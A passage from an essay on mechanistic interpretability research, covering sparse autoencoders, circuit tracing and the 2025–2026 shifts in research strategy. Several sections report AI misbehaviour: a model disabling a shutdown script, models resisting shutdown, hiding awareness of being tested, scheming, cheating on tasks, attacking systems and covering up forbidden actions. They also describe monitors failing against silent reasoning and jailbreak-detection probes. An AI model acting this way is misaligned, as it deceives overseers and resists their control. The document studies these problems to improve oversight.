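| 2.05 | 99.5% | 36% |
| 2.12 | 98.8% | 11% |
| 2.20 | 98% | 3.3% |
| 3.00 | 90% | 0.006% |

With the same numbers, a separate, much weaker language model with a loss of 3.0 would score 90% without explaining anything about the original model.

A real SAE falls near the second row. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes this SAE, which has 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, passing the model's activations through it reduces performance to that of a model trained with roughly 10% of the compute. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites the same 10% figure as an example of how much performance is lost by using SAEs. Bushnaq knew of no better reported score, and guessed that most SAEs would score between 1% and 10% or lower. These figures are for one SAE at one layer. Studying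 circuits requires inserting several, and their errors may compound.

Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind explained that the team there used loss recovered mainly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work, and added the raw losses to an updated paper so that readers could rescale them. Conmy also objected that Bushnaq's kind of measure takes a lot of resources, because it requires knowing how a range of smaller models perform. The measure also doesn't show whether an SAE is useful. Using the neurons themselves as "features" would give perfect reconstruction and no insight, and an SAE that misses most of a model might still pick out the one feature that a safety team needs. For ambitious interpretability, however, what matters is how much the method misses, and readers will form very different expectations from "98%" than from "a thirtieth".

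### From features to steps

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic turned to how features combine. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to imitate what a model's layers of neurons compute instead of only rewriting their activations. Substituting the transcoder for those neurons produces a "replacement model", whose computation researchers can trace from feature to feature. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original about half the time, on prompts that excluded the easiest cases. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, though they can't interpret those terms.

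*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". Suppressing the Texas features and activating California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the last word of the second line were active before it began that line.

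These experiments are more convincing than labels on features because the researchers used their account of the mechanism to predict what an intervention would do, then tested the prediction on the real model. But Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and wrote that even the successes captured a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can trace the information that passes from one word to another but can't explain why the model attended to the earlier word.

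Between 2020 and 2025, researchers moved from studying an image classifier to studying a commercial language model, but they had no common measure of how much they understood. They reported no overall figure in 2020, a share of loss in 2023, a share of variance in 2024, and in 2025 the share of outputs that matched and the share of prompts with satisfying results. These measures can't be compared directly, so the encouraging trend was largely in the size of the models.

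### A date for success

A month after the circuit-tracing papers, Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* stated Anthropic's goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei also said he would "bet strongly" that within 5–10 years (2030–2035), interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, "a true 'MRI for AI'". The 2027 date is a target for a lower standard, though it is easy to misquote as a forecast.

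Amodei also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. By those estimates, the MRI might well come too late, and the essay is mainly a plea to hurry. He urged researchers to join the field and rival companies to invest in it, and argued that export controls on chips could give researchers another year or two.

Amodei mostly cites the work on features and circuits as evidence. He also cites an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This exercise comes closer to the 2027 goal than anything else in the essay, but it was easier than the real task because the teams knew there was a flaw to find. Amodei concedes that a gap remains between cataloguing a model's concepts and making it safer.

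Recognition outside the field came later, when MIT Technology Review chose mechanistic interpretability as one of its breakthrough technologies for 2026. By then, some leading researchers had lost much of their confidence in SAEs.

### Could it be the wrong kind of system?

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott attacked mechanistic interpretability as a whole in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They worry about compressing a huge model into a short explanation, and they argue that neural networks are complex systems whose behaviour can't be reduced to the roles of separate parts. Similarly, weather forecasters work with fronts and pressure systems and would gain little from knowing the path of each air molecule. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather work from the top down, starting with representations spread across many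 neurons and relating those to behaviour.

If they are right, the successes since 2020 are real but misleading. Researchers will keep finding clean mechanisms, because some behaviours have them, and the published examples will keep getting more impressive, but the share of behaviour they cover will hardly rise. One would expect a method to give insight on a quarter of prompts if this view is correct, but also if the method is just in its first year. Researchers could tell the two apart by seeing whether the quarter grows with more work.

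In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers a version of the compression worry. Like Olah, Potts points to biology, and adds that networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. The point about closed systems is good, since researchers can repeat any experiment exactly. The point about design is weaker, because engineers design the training, not the mechanisms it produces. A better reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott might be that biology works at several levels at once, and so does circuit tracing, whose users already group related features by hand to get a readable diagram. Their objection then counts against relying on parts alone, which fewer people defend.

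Potts also answers critics who think interpretability hasn't improved any models, with two examples. The discovery of induction heads, components that help a model continue a repeated pattern, led to better versions of a rival network design. Careful study of how models represent the position of words helped make today's long inputs possible. Potts counts the second example as interpretability "in a broad sense", but almost any close study of networks would qualify in that sense, so the example lends little support to the narrower hope about features and circuits.

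On safety, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis to find or fix the problem. Potts writes that someone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risks should rely on adversarial behavioural testing for now and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment.

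Finally, Potts argues that people should be slow to dismiss a field, because number theory and neural networks both once looked irrelevant. These examples are a reason for caution, but they can't show how often dismissed fields succeed, because they include only fields that did.

### Did expectations form as the sociologists predict?

The promise-requirement cycle fits the middle of this history best. A broad promise about understanding networks became a list of milestones, and by 2024 the pressing one was getting SAEs to work on a large model. Templeton and colleagues opened their paper by recalling the concern that this might not be possible and reporting that they had done it. Their result did little to test whether millions of features would add up to an account of behaviour. Contrary to what van Lente and Rip's account would suggest, the researchers kept examining their founding ideas.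 Bricken and colleagues revised their picture of how superposition arranges features, gave up on training models without superposition, and stayed neutral on whether networks are actually made of features.

MacKenzie's certainty trough, the idea that people who are committed to a line of research but don't run the experiments are the most certain about it, fits the first months of 2025 rather well. In January, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with some thirty contributors, that the field had "considerable distance to cover" on most of its goals. Two of the contributors, Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey, also worked on Anthropic's circuit-tracing papers, which reported satisfying insight for only about one prompt in four. In April, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of being "on the verge of cracking interpretability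 in a big way". He also credited the team with finding over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, without mentioning that most of them were dead.

The difference in optimism may be due to audience as much as position, since Amodei was trying to recruit people and the review was written mostly for researchers. Not all the experimenters were cautious, either. Olah's group compared their work to the invention of the microscope, and the claim that engineering was now the main problem appears in both the 2023 technical paper and the announcement.

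SAEs also look a lot like one of Fujimura's standard packages. Superposition gave people from different backgrounds a common way to restate old puzzles, and SAEs were easy to pick up. Neel Nanda replicated the 2023 result on another small model and released trained SAEs and a tutorial. OpenAI released its own code the following year. Circuit tracing began differently, because Ameisen and colleagues used a resource-intensive method to answer a question that SAEs had left open. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let outsiders make the same kind of graph for popular open models without building the software themselves.

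## Why did the leading teams change their goals in 2025 and 2026?

In March 2025, the same month Anthropic published its circuit-tracing papers, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced it was cutting back its work on SAEs. That December it gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team reported that it had also moved towards present safety problems. The teams gave several different reasons for these changes, and only some of them are about whether full understanding is possible.

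### A test that SAEs should have won

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's features against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who did the Google DeepMind work, therefore looked for an indirect test. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already do something useful that simpler methods can't, on a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability.

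They chose to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with a jailbreak. The final test used different jailbreaks from the training data, so a detector had to generalise. The team also added prompts that include harmful text but ask for something innocent, such as repeating the text in capitals. They ran about 4,000 training examples and 3,850 final test examples through a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Google's open model.

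The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because it has so many numbers to use, a probe can rely on accidental patterns in the training data, such as the formatting of the harmful examples. The SAE version could use only a few SAE features. If those features matched real concepts such as danger or violence, it should avoid relying on those patterns and work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

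The SAE-based detectors coped worse with unfamiliar data than the linear probe did. The team scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data in the final test. A detector built on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One built on about twenty features could, and it did well on new examples of the familiar kinds but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

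Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, to see what information the reconstruction left out. The probe lost only 0.0018 in performance on familiar data, but 0.048 on the final test. The missing information therefore mattered mostly when the prompts changed, and a safety monitor has to work in those conditions.

The comparison was a little unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to clean the data. One SAE feature that separated the two classes very well turned out to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only their harmless examples contained questions. Fixing this helped the linear probe too. Smith and colleagues were also unsure whether even a perfect SAE should have won. "Harmful intent" may be a fuzzy category that depends on who does the labelling. If so, no short list of clean concepts would capture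 it. The experiment therefore showed that the team's prediction was wrong, but it was less clear why. The team called the result disheartening but said it wasn't enough on its own to change direction.

### Did other people get the same result?

The team changed its goals because several other projects had produced similar results at about the same time. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on many datasets to see what SAEs add to existing methods. SAEs did better than the baselines on some datasets, but a combination of SAEs and baselines did not consistently beat a combination of baselines alone. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers described their results as "substantially more negative" than the ones they had posted a few months earlier.

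This wasn't a fully independent check, since Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan of the DeepMind team were co-authors. Smith and colleagues also cited other groups' negative results on steering, making models forget dangerous knowledge, and detecting deception. Anthropic had found SAEs slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse, apparently because its SAE probes could pool evidence from the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a more flexible ordinary probe could generally do as well.

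Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so a separate group, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data built from features they had chosen themselves (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). The SAEs recovered 9% of those features. This is a much more direct test of whether SAEs find the features that are there, but it depends on the artificial data resembling the inside of a real model, which nobody can confirm without knowing the real model's features.

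SAEs remained useful for suggesting hypotheses when researchers don't know which concept they are looking for. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's change of course, calls them "actually pretty great" at this, but says they do worse than probes and steering vectors when the concept is known. For instance, researchers had used SAEs to find features that were active when a model recognised a person or place it knew facts about, and adjusting those features changed whether the model answered or said it didn't know. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, argues that this distinction between known and unknown concepts reconciles most of the positive and negative results on SAEs.

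The distinction seems right as a description, but SAEs used for discovery also need to be compared with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues had also hoped that SAEs would be good at exposing accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but they got similar results with simple methods.

### From one method to a whole strategy

None of this obliged anyone to give up on fully understanding models, because SAEs are only one way to try. By July 2025, though, Nanda's doubts had become more general. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda that month for 80,000 Hours, summarised his view as being that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was "probably dead". In Wiblin's summary, the barriers were too great to overcome before competition pushed companies to deploy AI at or above human level. A listener could accept that the problem is very hard without accepting that time is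 so short, or the reverse.

The first premise of the team's December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is that ambitious work had made disappointing progress, at DeepMind and elsewhere. A larger SAE picks up concepts that were part of a smaller one's error, so the error isn't just noise. When researchers disable one component of a network, others partly make up for it, so the experiment gives a misleading picture of what the component was doing. There is also more to explain, because current models reason at length, use software tools and act over many steps.

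The team suspects that networks contain some legible structure plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that interpretability has so far succeeded with the legible part. If so, early progress would be a poor guide to progress on the rest. The team says its change of strategy doesn't depend on this suspicion. There is no obvious way to test it yet.

A second premise is that the models had changed. Before 2025, the worry that a model might notice it was being tested and behave differently was mostly theoretical. By the end of that year, researchers could study this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with apparent scheming and cheating on tasks. This made pragmatic work more attractive, whether or not ambitious work had become less so. Readers can easily miss this premise if they take the post as a declaration that ambitious work has failed.

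The team also wanted proxy tasks to show whether research was getting anywhere. It had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations and how few features they use, without being able to say what any particular error rate would allow a person to do. Looking back, the team thought it had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs would lead to an interpretable account of any activation. (How well proxy tasks can measure an agenda's prospects is a question in its own right.)

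The last premise is that researchers should try simple methods first. In some experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they said in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining its activations. The organisation Palisade later found that some OpenAI models still occasionally resisted under the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain every case. But the episode fits a broader change in the team's views, as it no longer thinks that methods that look inside a model are inherently more rigorous than methods that don't.

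### What the Sonnet example supports

The DeepMind team's main evidence was Anthropic's test of Sonnet 4.5, in which measured misalignment rose from 0% to roughly 8% after researchers reduced the model's awareness of being tested. The DeepMind team adds that in 2024 they would have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of intervention easier, so this is a second failed prediction, along with the one about harmful requests.

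The team points out a possible flaw in the 8% figure. Besides hiding the signs of a test, the internal change might have added some tendency to misbehave. If so, it would have created part of the misalignment it seemed to reveal. The team doesn't believe this happened, but says anyone using the technique should check for it.

The steering work is also a slightly awkward example of the recommended way of working, because Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic didn't begin with a proxy task. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but is wary of concentrating on them during the research. DeepMind's team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so it can nearly always find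 something interesting by exploring, and that most researchers have neither advantage. That may well be true, but the example is still better evidence for using simple methods and studying capable models than for choosing the task in advance.

### Gao's case for understanding

Leo Gao replied four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The post was Gao's personal opinion, so it doesn't commit OpenAI to the opposite of Google DeepMind's strategy.

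Gao compares shallow methods with debugging a program by making it print messages as it runs. Each message reveals a little, and the programmer can form a plausible but wrong picture of the program. A proper debugger, which shows the program's whole state, often exposes several false assumptions at once. Understanding a model should help most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as that the model is honest or that it is scheming.

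The other argument is about how long results last. The AI that safety researchers worry about most will probably differ a lot from today's, so interventions that work now may stop working. Someone who understands why an intervention works has a better chance of predicting which changes to the model will break it. Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

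As evidence of progress, Gao compares two attempts to explain simple behaviours. In 2022, researchers worked out how a small language model finishes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. These heads had over 1,500 channels in total, 64 in each, and the circuit left out the model's layers of neurons. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained new models without most of the connections between components. In these weight-sparse models, they could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A person can often fully understand the resulting circuit in a day.

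The newer circuits also passed a somewhat stricter version of the test that disables everything outside the circuit. Researchers disable those parts by substituting average values. If the averages come from examples of the task itself, they supply whatever those examples have in common, such as the fact that each sentence mentions two people. Gao's group took the averages from the model's general training text, so the circuit had to supply more of that information itself. Even so, Gao says that components picked at random from the whole model are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

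The main limitation is that these are new models, built to be easier to understand. The result shows that a network can carry out such behaviours in a form that people can follow, but people had at least as much doubt about whether existing networks do. Gao guesses that the technique can be extended to existing models, perhaps one narrow part at a time, but he doesn't expect sparse training itself to reach the largest models. The hope is that a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. This plan is reasonable if there is time to repeat the process several times.

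### Does pragmatic work lose the understanding?

Some critics of the pivot worry that researchers who keep any method that beats a baseline will end up with a collection of tricks. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that asking how each project will have an impact steers people away from important science, and gave the example of Darwin having to explain in advance how the theory of evolution would change the world. The commenter wanted more work that, if it succeeded, would let people know beforehand that the AI is safe. A defender of the team replied that most progress comes from incremental work, and that such work can prevent a catastrophe even if nobody can be sure in advance that it will.

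Another commenter worried that a contest held on today's models could lead researchers to pick the wrong method for the more capable models that matter. One easy way to find out what a model is hiding is to write the first few words of its answer and let it continue. DeepMind's team had found that this worked surprisingly well, but it may work only because current models don't resist it, and a more capable model might. The commenter suggested training models that already have the awkward properties expected of future ones, and comparing methods on those.

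Developers who use a signal from inside a model to decide how to train it may also teach the model to hide that signal. A commenter sympathetic to Gao thought that this limits what pragmatic methods can achieve, and that deeper understanding would raise the limit by letting developers correct the cause of a problem.

The DeepMind team accepts much of this. It gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly reasons about lying, so it scores very well on the benchmark but misses real deception. The team also points out that a proxy task can test understanding directly, as when people look for a flaw that others have hidden in a model. Team members disagree about how much basic science the field needs, but they agree that somebody should be doing it.

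The critics seem right that an advantage over today's baselines can disappear, but they haven't shown that deeper understanding will be ready before it does. The person who objected most carefully to Gao's goal called full human understanding unattainable, but still wanted most of the ambitious agendas to continue, partly because their results are more likely to carry over to different kinds of AI.

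### Anthropic's change of priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) described a similar move at Anthropic. The team had focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand models' mechanisms fully by breaking models into interpretable components and working out how the components interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted substantially towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also taken up new ways of describing a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction.

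Lindsey starts from the need for interpretability in present safety work. Anthropic increasingly needs it to understand misbehaviour, to catch it during training and use, and to anticipate how training will shape a model. Two developments have made this more pressing:

- Reading what a model writes is becoming a less dependable way to monitor it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the thinking happens silently, monitors have to look at activations.
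- There are now real incidents to investigate. AI systems, Claude among them, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. The investigations often turn on what the model was "thinking" at the time, and Anthropic has to be able to explain the answer publicly.

These reasons are about urgency. Each would hold even if the older programme were going well, so they aren't evidence that full understanding proved infeasible. They don't show that it remains feasible either. A team can be drawn to urgent work and also be discouraged about its old work, and an announcement of priorities is unlikely to show how discouraged it is.

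Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has set a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words is closer to that goal than a complete catalogue of mechanisms would be, so in that respect Anthropic's researchers were moving towards it. The goal still looks a long way from being met.

They also had a new tool that turns an activation into ordinary English, introduced earlier in 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One copy of the model describes the activation, a second copy tries to rebuild it from the description alone, and training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method turned up cases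 in which the model believed it was being tested and didn't say so.

The new method's training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers had to check their findings by other means. But in tests on a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with the tool investigated better than agents using the baselines. Kantamneni had led the paper that found little use for SAEs in probing, and Lindsey co-authored the paper on the new method. The new method probably made the shift at Anthropic more attractive, though this is an inference from the dates and the people involved.

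### Evidence, time and alternatives

A team can drop a research goal because it learns the goal is harder than it thought, because it has less time, or because it finds something better to do. In the funders' formula, evidence that the goal is harder lowers the share of the problem that extra work would solve. A nearer deadline can lower that share too, even if nobody has learned anything new about neural networks. A better alternative doesn't change the share, but it makes the original goal less worthwhile by comparison. One way to tell these causes apart is to ask what would make the team return to the goal.

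DeepMind based its March 2025 decision about SAEs mostly on technical evidence about that one method, and deadlines had little influence. Linear probes, the alternative, had been available all along, but how well they worked was a new finding. Smith and colleagues said they might return to SAEs if somebody made significant progress on the method's core problems, and they stressed how hard it is to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

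All three causes are present in the December 2025 pivot, but their relative importance is harder to judge. The team was disappointed with ambitious work and thought that powerful AI might come soon. But it said that it would want frequent feedback from real tasks even if such AI were 20 years away, and that the best argument for the new approach was that it seemed to be having an impact. So more time alone probably wouldn't bring the team back to ambitious work. A more accurate SAE probably wouldn't either, because the team now thinks that ambitious work should also be judged by what it achieves on tasks. Ambitious research would have to produce a method that does something important that simple methods can't.

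Lindsey's reasons for the change at Anthropic concern what is needed now, and better tools were probably a second cause. If monitoring became easy again and the incidents stopped, Lindsey's reasons for leaving the older programme would weaken, regardless of how the science had developed.

Over these two years, DeepMind's researchers stopped believing that a little more work on SAEs would make models easy to read, that a few SAE features would generalise better than a plain probe, and that a lower reconstruction error meant progress. Both companies also dropped full understanding as their main near-term goal.

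Researchers still believe that a model's internals contain useful information, and if anything the failed SAE test strengthened that belief. A linear probe scored 0.999 on unfamiliar jailbreaks, so something in the activations tracks harmful intent very closely. DeepMind's team has not ruled out reverse-engineering. Gao agrees with them that current explanations are very incomplete, but disagrees about how fast they can improve and how valuable a more complete explanation would be.

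## Did the field misread the evidence that neurons are tangled?

While Google DeepMind and Anthropic were turning away from full understanding as a near-term goal, Nick Cammarata, who had helped make that goal look so hard, had become more optimistic about it. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that researchers, himself included, had misread the examples that convinced them neurons are tangled. If so, they could have gone on studying neurons directly, without first training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to untangle them.

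Cammarata is hopeful both that researchers misread those examples and that readable neurons would make a whole model understandable. These are separate claims, and he could easily be right about the first but wrong about the second.

### A cat, a car and some dogs

Both famous examples come from InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues analyzed by hand for *Zoom In*. One was a neuron that responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The researchers couldn't think of a sensible category containing both, and the neuron became the standard illustration of polysemanticity.

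The other piece of evidence was a circuit, and it mattered more for the theory. One layer of the network had a neuron that detected cars cleanly, but in the next layer the car signal seemed to spread over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Bad training might explain a network that never separated cars from dogs, but this one had separated them and then apparently mixed them again. That looked like a way of saving space. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so a later layer could work out from the pattern across the dog neurons which one was there.

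Overlapping features in this way is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that very small networks do this when features are rare enough, and that the switch from dropping extra features to overlapping them is abrupt. They also warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

The hypothesis made SAEs seem necessary. If a network puts two features in one neuron only because they rarely occur together, many other pairings would have worked almost as well. A researcher would then learn almost nothing from knowing which features share a neuron, and it would make sense to train a second model to separate them. In July 2026, the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* still cited polysemantic neurons as a reason the algorithms inside language models are so hard to find.

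But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had pointed out that a neuron with mixed meanings isn't by itself evidence of superposition. Suppose there are two neurons and two features, and the features point along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. This isn't superposition, because there are no more features than neurons, and the features are at right angles, so they don't interfere. The cat-and-car neuron could have had a similar explanation. The dog circuit was harder to explain this way, because it seemed to show the packing as it happened.

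### The same examples, read again

Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was detecting a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. On the dog circuit, he objects that nothing later in the network uses the combination. Storing a car signal among dog neurons saves space only if a later part of the network recovers it.

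Without a reader, a more mundane explanation is possible, which Olah (2023) called composition and had already distinguished from superposition in *Distributed Representations*. A taxi might activate one neuron for wheels, another for yellow paint and a third for roof signs, because it has all three. Several neurons are active for one object, as in superposition, but each keeps its usual meaning. Some "dog" neurons may likewise have responded to something that cars and dogs share.

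Cammarata says the dog circuit was the only one of its kind he ever saw, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second. He blames the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1's last layer on its architecture and on weak tools. When he trained a version with later design improvements, without changing its size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car, and in the large ones that neuron split into several.

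The size comparison is probably his best evidence. Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated things in the same neuron, but he found related things grouped together. Still, "easy to interpret" is a judgement, and the clean network isn't the one the field originally studied. When he retrained the original design, the deep layers were still hard to interpret. He followed the least legible neurons through training and concluded that they were gradually coming to respond to related inputs, a pattern he calls recursive generalisation. For example, one text neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

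That explanation is appealing but rather flexible, since a patient reader can connect almost any two concepts. It could be tested by showing judges pairs of things that share a neuron, mixed with random pairs, without telling them which are which. If the judges rated the real pairs as no more related than the random ones, recursive generalisation would be an explanation people make up after seeing the pairs.

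Results from AlexNet, another old network, are less encouraging. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that explanations of this 2012 image classifier were less complete and harder to understand when built on neurons than when built on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This fits both Cammarata's view that old architectures were a bad place to look and the view that neurons are readable only in favourable networks.

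Researchers should be able to settle the dispute about the dog circuit, because they can still run the original network. They could search the later layers for a neuron whose incoming weights add up the car part of the dog neurons' activity and cancel the dog part. If they found one, and cutting those weights made the network worse at recognizing cars, the 2020 interpretation would be right after all. They could test the other neuron by showing the network V shapes without cats or cars, and cats and cars without the V, to see which activate it. A systematic search for more circuits like the dog circuit would also show whether such circuits are rare or whether people stopped looking once they had a good example.

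### How much rested on one circuit?

The field had other reasons to think neurons were hard to read. Neurons got low scores in Anthropic's one-layer language model, and an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. So researchers had many examples of neurons they couldn't read, but very few that showed why those neurons were hard to read.

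Researchers chose a remedy based on what they thought caused the tangling. Someone who blamed bad architecture would have tried other architectures, while someone who blamed superposition would train SAEs, as many people did. Repeating a memorable example across papers adds no evidence, although it can feel as if it does. The original papers presented their claims as tentative, but a newcomer a few years later could easily have first met superposition as the reason for training SAEs, and only later, if at all, as a hypothesis supported by one known circuit.

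Cammarata's rereading has some of the same weaknesses. It comes from one of the people who produced the original interpretation, it relies on a few vivid cases, and he calls it a working hypothesis. He also works for Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools and raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Latent.Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026). His essay doesn't simply defend the company's earlier position. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* describes Goodfire's chief executive discussing "breakthrough results" in resolving superposition with SAEs. But Goodfire benefits from good news about understanding models, whichever method produces it. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks about acquiring or working with Goodfire,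 and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Ninety per cent of what?

Cammarata gives preliminary figures for one language model, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of what he calls "neuron poles" do a single main job, though these often also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and nobody yet understands the remaining 2 to 4%.

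A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In many current language models, a neuron computes

*a* = SiLU(*g*) × *u*

where *g* (the "gate") and *u* are two different weighted sums of the neuron's inputs. SiLU is a function that stays near zero when *g* is well below zero and is close to *g* itself when *g* is large. When the gate is open, *a* therefore takes the sign of *u*. The neuron has a fixed output vector, which it adds to the model's running state when *a* is positive and subtracts when *a* is negative, so the two signs can do different jobs. Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap studied one such neuron in Llama 3.1. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report, it promotes the word "John" through its negative activations.

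Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately is reasonable, because the rest of the model can respond differently to each. But it makes the figure hard to compare with older ones, because a neuron with one function on its positive side and an unrelated function on its negative side counts as two clean poles. If the two poles of a neuron were clean independently of each other, 90% clean poles would mean that only 81% of neurons were clean on both sides.

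The percentage also depends on the activation threshold. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, but it also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage changes with how many of the weaker activations are included, with the neuron's depth in the network and with what the reader regards as "one thing". He included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without it. In small samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of the neurons weren't arbitrary mixtures on strong activations. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) says researchers stopped reading neurons directly partly because no threshold was stated and readings didn't carry over from one study to the next.

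In other measurements, ordinary neurons look harder to interpret. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) had a language model describe each neuron from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to sort 20 new passages, half of which activated the neuron. In a network designed so that few neurons are active at once, the average accuracy was 0.866. That was 43% higher than in a conventional network with the same loss, which therefore scored about 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The gap supports the idea that architecture affects how easy neurons are to interpret, but not that neurons in ordinary networks are already easy to interpret.

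*DUNE* (2026) describes neurons in a small Gemma 3 model, which has less than a hundredth of Qwen3-32B's parameters. One neuron responds to both web styling and conversational prose, and another responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software. A third has an automated interpretability score of 0.93 even though it responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning.

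*Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that, if activations can't go below zero and activity carries an energy penalty, the best code for sparse concepts represents individual concepts with individual neurons. The gated neurons in Qwen3 can go below zero, so the theorem doesn't cover them as it stands.

### The companion paper

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. They tested three ways in which neurons might have been a hopeless unit of study.

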